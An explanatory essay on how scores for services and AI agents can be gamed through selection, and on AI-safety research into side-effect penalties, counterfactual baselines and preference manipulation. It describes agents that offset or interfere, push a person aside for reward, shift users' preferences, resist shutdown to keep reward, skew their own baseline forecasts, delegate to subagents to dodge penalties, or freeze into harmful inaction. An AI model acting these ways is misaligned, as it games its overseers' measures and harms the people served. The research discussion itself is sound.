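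Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied usage data from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to hundreds of models. In *State of AI*, they found that some early groups of users kept using a model far longer than people who arrived later. They think these users stayed because the model happened to meet a need that earlier models hadn't. If so, a model's long-standing users are unusually well matched to it, and their opinions are a poor guide to what a newcomer would think. However, OpenRouter has a commercial interest in the subject, and its data can't distinguish people who switched to another supplier from people who stopped using the model.

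Satisfaction surveys have the same problem. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed chatbot users in late 2025, mostly through online technology forums, about products they had used in the previous six months. People who had used ChatGPT for longer were slightly more satisfied with it. Awan and colleagues suggest survivorship as an explanation, because dissatisfied people are more likely to have stopped using it.

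The survey couldn't test this explanation because it didn't follow anyone over time. It found a much larger gap between people whose first chatbot was ChatGPT, who rated it 4.16 out of 5, and people who started with another chatbot, who rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues attributed this gap to habit and expectations. Selection could also contribute, since people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it too long ago to be included in the survey.

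### Counting the questions a model declines

A language model can also change its score by choosing which questions to answer, much as a surgeon can by choosing whom to operate on. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 70 right. Another declines 30 and gets 60 of the other 70 right.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share right, attempted | Share right, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
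| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Declines 30 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 86% | 60% |

Scoring a model only on the questions it attempts rewards it for avoiding hard ones, since it could score 100% by answering one easy question. Scoring it on every question removes this reward, just as scoring a service on a fixed list of people removes the reward for turning some away. But this also gives "I don't know" the same score as a confident wrong answer, so the model can only gain by guessing.

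The remedy is to keep all 100 questions in the denominator and state openly how declined questions are scored, as an evaluator must for people who die or leave. If a right answer earns one point, a declined question earns none and a wrong answer loses one, the second model scores higher, by 50 points to 40. If a wrong answer loses only a quarter of a point, the first scores higher, by 62.5 to 57.5. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong answer about a drug dose can do much more harm than one in a pub quiz.

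## Can an artificial agent be scored against a world without its actions?

A company can measure what a new software version changes by keeping some users on the old one as a holdout. A house-cleaning robot has no second, untouched house to serve that purpose, so researchers in AI safety have proposed comparing the world an artificial agent produces with a prediction of the world without its actions.

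They started from a different problem. If an agent earns a reward only for carrying a box across a room, nothing stops it from breaking a vase on the way, and its designer can't list everything it should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that pay a penalty for changing their surroundings. At step $t$, the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and receives

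$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state is from it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the agent walks around the vase, because breaking it would save only a little time. It still breaks eggs when someone asks for an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

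### Three worlds for comparison

The penalty's effect depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compared three.

| Baseline | Formula | The world it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $s'_t = s_0$ | The world when the agent began |
| Inaction | $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$ | The world now, had the agent never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$ | The world now, had the agent skipped only its last action |

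The starting state is a poor baseline when the world changes on its own. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a customer who will eat it. The agent has to reach a certain square and can get there just as fast without touching the sushi. But eating is irreversible and takes the world further from its starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues use the term *interference* for preventing changes that the agent did not cause.

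The inaction baseline removes that reason, since the customer eats the sushi in the world without the agent too. But it creates another problem when the belt carries a vase that will break at the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. In the world where it never acted, the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline at every later step. Suppose the agent loses a point for each of those steps and 18 remain. It loses 18 points if it leaves the vase where it is safe, but only a point or two if it puts the vase back on the belt at once, and it keeps the 50 either way. Undoing an earlier action to get closer to the baseline is called *offsetting*.

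The stepwise baseline penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it. After the agent has taken the vase off the belt, doing nothing would leave it off, so the agent can't reduce its penalty by putting the vase back.

### Which agents failed

Krakovna and colleagues combined each baseline with three ways of measuring distance. *Unreachability* asks only how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. *Relative reachability* asks how many other states have become harder to reach:

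$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big),$$

where $R(x; y)$ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the more easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$. *Attainable utility*, a measure from Alexander Turner and colleagues, asks how much the agent's ability to achieve various other goals has changed.

The researchers trained simple agents in worlds of a few squares each. In one test, a box blocked the agent's way. The agent could push it into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

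| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Relative reachability and attainable utility took the dish away | All passed | All passed |
| Vase | All passed | Five of eight versions put the vase back, and a sixth sometimes did | All passed |
| Box | Unreachability failed | Unreachability failed | Unreachability failed |

Unreachability passed the sushi test only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choice. The same flaw made it fail the box test, where both routes were irreversible and so received the same penalty.

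Only the stepwise baseline, combined with either of the other two measures, passed all three tests in every version. But the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, which no agent has outside a simplified test environment.

### Good and bad ways of undoing things

Comparing the two worlds only one step ahead would miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase *on* the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Users of the stepwise baseline therefore run simulations of both worlds into the future, called inaction rollouts, with the agent idle in each, and compare the results.

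Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline can give the wrong incentive, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) showed in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. Closing the door afterward doesn't reverse the penalty, so the agent leaves it open and the vase breaks. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, because it compares the outcome with a world where nobody opened the door and the vase stayed whole.

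Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting. Putting the vase back is bad because it undoes the effect the task was meant to achieve, while closing the door is good because it undoes only a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues now recommend the inaction baseline, with a reward for every moment the vase is off the belt instead of a single reward for removing it, so that the agent would lose more by putting it back.

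Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm that follows from finishing the task. Many tasks have no clear end point. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting an unsolved problem that needs a new baseline.

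The 2020 paper also gives an exact test for interference. The test removes the task reward and leaves only the extra reward meant to prevent side effects. If any policy then does better than the default of doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere. The paper's own method rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but counts only tasks that would also have been achievable by default. The paper proves that this method passes the test in environments without randomness. The agent always took the sushi when the method left out the comparison to the default, and never took it when the comparison was included. When a small neural network estimated the values, the rates were 0.64 per episode without the comparison and 0.05 with it.

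The comparison is harder when events are random. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a visitor will walk into the room and break the vase. The agent should not stop the visitor if that happens, and should not break the vase itself if it doesn't. An average over the two outcomes matches neither, so the agent has to be compared with what would have happened on this particular occasion without its actions. That requires replaying the same random events, which is possible in a simulator but not in the real world.

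### A member who leaves, one driven out and a newcomer

These papers deal with vases and boxes. Applying their baselines to a served population, as follows, is an illustration and not a published result.

Suppose an agent handles appointments and outreach for a clinic whose human staff would keep it running without the agent. The agent loses one point per month for each person whose membership differs from the baseline. Ana moves to another city in April, whatever the agent does. Ben leaves in April because the agent kept cancelling his appointments in March. Cara joins in April because the agent wrote to her in March. The table gives the penalties up to the end of December if nothing else changes.

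| | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction, with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who would have left anyway | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, whom the agent drove out | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Cara, whom the agent attracted | 9 | 9 | 1 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to make it hard for Ana to leave, which is interference. It also has a reason to turn Cara away, even if she found the clinic by herself.

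Under the inaction baseline, Ana correctly adds nothing to the penalty. If the agent repairs the damage to Ben by winning him back in June, the penalty falls by seven points, as it should. But getting rid of Cara in June also counts as a correction and lowers the penalty by seven points.

The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to get rid of Cara, but also no reason to win Ben back. The agent would lose a second point for bringing him back, because he would have stayed away if it had done nothing that month. Without rollouts, the agent would have lost no points for driving him out, because by April he would have left whatever it did next.

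Penalizing the agent only for missing members would protect Cara and keep the incentive to win Ben back. But the agent could then raise the clinic's average without penalty by recruiting any number of people who score well.

Neglect is harder to penalize. If the agent stops helping someone, its conduct matches the stepwise baseline, so it receives no penalty when that person gives up and leaves. The inaction baseline would produce a penalty only if staff would have helped in the agent's place. If the agent is the whole service, nobody would have been a member in the world where it never acted, so the departure doesn't count as a loss.

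### Measuring value from the world without an agent

An evaluator can ask whether an agent makes the world better or worse than it would have been without the agent, instead of penalizing every change. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this comparison to distinguish beneficial agents from harmful ones. It adds a separate description of how the world changes when nobody deploys the agent, which can include people carrying on with their work. The expected value of that world is the *baseline value*, $V^{\emptyset}$, and an agent does harm if its own expected value is lower.

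A robot that knocks over a vase makes the world worse than it would have been without the robot, but doesn't cause a catastrophe. To measure how bad an outcome is, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want. If the world without the agent is worth 7 and the unrelated world is worth 1, an agent that lowers the value to 4 has reduced it by half the difference between the two.

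Scoring an agent by its difference from the baseline can still reward it for dropping low scorers, because subtracting the same number from every result doesn't change which result is highest. As in a clinical trial, the average with the agent has to include the people it drops. Marklund and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by measuring value by everything the designer cares about, but nobody knows how to write that down.

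### When the agent can change what people want

An agent can also raise its score by changing people's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob would at first rate this at −100, but once he had become a conspiracy theorist he would rate it at +100 each time. If the system's score is the sum of the ratings he gives at the time, its total is −100 after the first day, 0 after the second and +100 after the third.

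They compare eight objectives for such a system.

| Objective | How it judges the system's actions | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | Protection against making people easier to please |
| Final reward | By the person's preferences at the end | Any say for the person's earlier self |
| Initial reward | By the person's preferences at the start | Room for the person to change their mind |
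| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | Help in improving on those preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, which must develop as they would have without the system | Most useful actions, in many cases |
| Myopic reward | By current preferences, one step at a time | Planning, without ruling out quick tricks such as clickbait |
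| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Neutrality about which preferences are right |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the person could come to have, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | Any benefit that even one of those sets would count as a loss |

The natural shifts reward is the closest to a counterfactual baseline. If $\theta$ stands for a set of preferences and $R_\theta$ for the ratings it produces, the system maximizes the expected value of

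$$\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist no longer pays, because the Bob who would have existed without the system does the rating.

The objective can still lead a system to make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. Left alone, he would keep the ambition but never act on it. A system that serves the preferences he would have if left alone pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

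Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight objectives either rewards some influence that people would object to or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. For Bob, for example, ParetoUD permits only inaction. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) criticizes systems that aim to satisfy expressed preferences on related grounds, arguing that satisfaction alone doesn't show whether a system respects people's choices or shapes what they want.

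They study changes in preferences, not in membership. Bob can still be asked after his beliefs change, whereas someone who leaves a service disappears from its ratings. But the natural shifts formula has a counterpart for membership, which they don't discuss. An evaluator could weight each person's outcome by the probability that they would have been a member if the agent had done nothing, and count that outcome whether or not they are actually a member.

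This is a fixed cohort drawn from a prediction, so the agent lowers its score if it drops people who would have stayed and they do worse elsewhere. Ana, who was leaving anyway, hardly counts after April. But Cara, whom the agent attracted, doesn't count at all, so the agent could neglect her without lowering its score.

### Removing the reward for changing membership

Another approach uses the world without the agent in the score only for the part that the agent shouldn't profit from influencing. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by manipulating it, as with people's political beliefs. The agent receives credit for the effects of its actions except those that work by changing the delicate part.

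To score an action $a$, the evaluator estimates

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, \mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\, a},$$

the total reward if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$, while the delicate part $\mathbf{Z}$ develops as it would have after a default action $\bar a$.

In one example, an agent is fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, where the short way earns nothing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. The path-specific objective removes the reward for pushing, but an agent that has pushed someone in by accident can still take advantage of the cleared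 path.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on the toy news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues. When they treated users' interests as delicate, the recommender changed those interests less and lost little accuracy. They did not treat users' loyalty as delicate, because they thought it was fine for a recommender to build it through good service. Loyalty determined which users came back, and it drifted about as much as before, so the recommender could still influence who its users were.

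Closing that route would mean treating membership itself as delicate. In the service with 100 people, an agent that dropped the 20 would then receive 7.0, the score it would have had with them still enrolled. It would gain nothing by dropping them, but it would also lose nothing, because the 0.2 points of harm they suffer elsewhere would come through the route that the score excludes. If serving them took any effort, the agent would do slightly better by dropping them. The hypothetical strategy for clinical trials has the same weakness.

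The method also requires a lot of causal knowledge. The designer has to decide which parts of the world are delicate, observe them, and map what affects what. Someone then has to forecast how membership would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule of thumb about how things usually change, or freezing the delicate part as it is now. All three worked about equally well in the recommender, but freezing makes sense only where little would have changed anyway.

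Experiments usually can't supply the knowledge needed for this score. Suppose the agent shortens appointments, which directly affects patients' health and also changes who leaves next month. The score requires the health effect of short appointments on the patients who would have been there if appointments had stayed long. A trial of short appointments changes both health and who leaves, so it can't isolate that effect. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify such effects when they extend beyond a single step, although a simulation can.

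Finally, removing a reward protects only things that are unlikely to go wrong by accident, a property called stability. In the recommender example, users' interests were not stable, because even a recommender that chose articles at random changed them somewhat.

### An agent that can reach its own baseline

Services run by people have influenced the lists and records used to score them, but an insurer that adds diagnoses can't rewrite Medicare's risk-adjustment formula. An artificial agent may have access to the records, the model that predicts outcomes and the estimate of what would have happened without it, which in many proposals the agent makes itself. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) points out that one such proposal assumes the agent does not tamper with its own model of the world.

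If an agent predicted that the 20 low scorers would have left anyway, the inaction baseline would not penalize it for dropping them. The agent would not need to falsify anything it had observed. Nobody could check its prediction, because the world it describes never happens. Training could favor agents whose forecasts happen to improve their scores, just as expansion favored the clinic with the long form.

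The experiments in the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues show how an agent's own history can affect its baseline. The agents estimated the effect of doing nothing from the times they had tried it, and assumed that nothing would change in situations where they hadn't. This worked about as well as an exact baseline in the small worlds used for the experiments. But in a clinic where patients come and go, an agent that had rarely done nothing would assume that every patient would stay if it didn't act.

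The obvious precaution is for someone else to set the baseline beforehand. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to price the risks that AI agents take on a company's behalf, compares each action with a null action ("no-op") fixed by contract, so the company running the agent can't choose a more flattering comparison after seeing the price. Farquhar and colleagues similarly require that the estimate of the delicate part not depend on anything the agent's current action affects. Both rules help with the choice of baseline, but someone still has to predict what would happen under it.

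An agent can also avoid some penalties by building a second agent to act for it. Naiff and Goel describe this problem with penalties that limit how much an agent increases its own abilities. A penalty based on what happens to the members would be harder to avoid this way, provided the evaluator traced the second agent's effects back to the first.

### When doing nothing does harm

Without a job-training program, people find work by themselves or go elsewhere. But when an agent is already in control of something, inaction can be disastrous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. Compared with a crash, almost any driving looks harmless. Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road the agent wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash caused by doing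 nothing.

Penalizing an agent for changing its environment can also discourage it from rescuing someone. Tong, Lu and colleagues (*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, 2025) built a small world based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a vat to save a child trapped inside. In the basic version, the vat stands on the agent's shortest route to its goal.

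| What the agent was trained on | Rescue rate | Share of vats left intact |
|---|---|---|
| The goal alone | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| The goal and a stepwise penalty for side effects | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| The goal, the penalty and a reward for improving the other person's situation | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The first agent saved the person only because the vat was in its way. In a version with the vat off its route, it saved nobody. The penalty then made the second agent careful with the vat, so it did not save the person inside. Tong and colleagues restored the rescues by adding a reward for the good the agent could do, which again requires someone to decide whose good counts.

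A penalty used by itself can stop an agent from doing anything, which *RLVP* (2026) calls the inaction trap. In its experiments, when agents were trained on a penalty with no reward for results, task success fell to zero in every run. A service scored only on how little it changed its membership would likewise do best by leaving everyone alone.

One alternative is to compare each action with a sensible default instead of with nothing. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent's reward for action $a$ is

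$$R_t(a) = Y_t(a) - \beta \cdot HR(X_t; a, a'),$$

where $Y_t(a)$ is the outcome, $X_t$ describes the situation and $HR$ is the rate of harm relative to a reference action $a'$. The designer can specify the reference action or take it from an existing policy. For a patient with early-stage disease, surgery might be compared with a less invasive treatment. This suits services well, because ordinary care is usually a fairer comparison than no care. But if the existing policy already neglects people like the 20, an agent that continues to neglect them does no harm by this measure.

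Even a carefully chosen default stops being a meaningful baseline over long periods. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing the old effects of a system that has run for years could do severe harm, because people plan their lives around it. In a chaotic world, almost any action eventually changes a great deal. Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent able to foresee those changes would either stop acting altogether or, if the penalty were small enough to let it act, cause real damage that the penalty doesn't distinguish from other changes.

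Naiff and Goel propose counting only effects that someone could roughly predict. They give an example of an unpredictable effect, in which lifting a finger now changes the weather, which delays a conception by seconds, so that a different child is born. In the same way, an agent that ran a school system for decades would teach many children who would not have existed without it. The list of pupils from the world where it never acted would contain other children, whom the agent could not teach because they would never be born if it acted.
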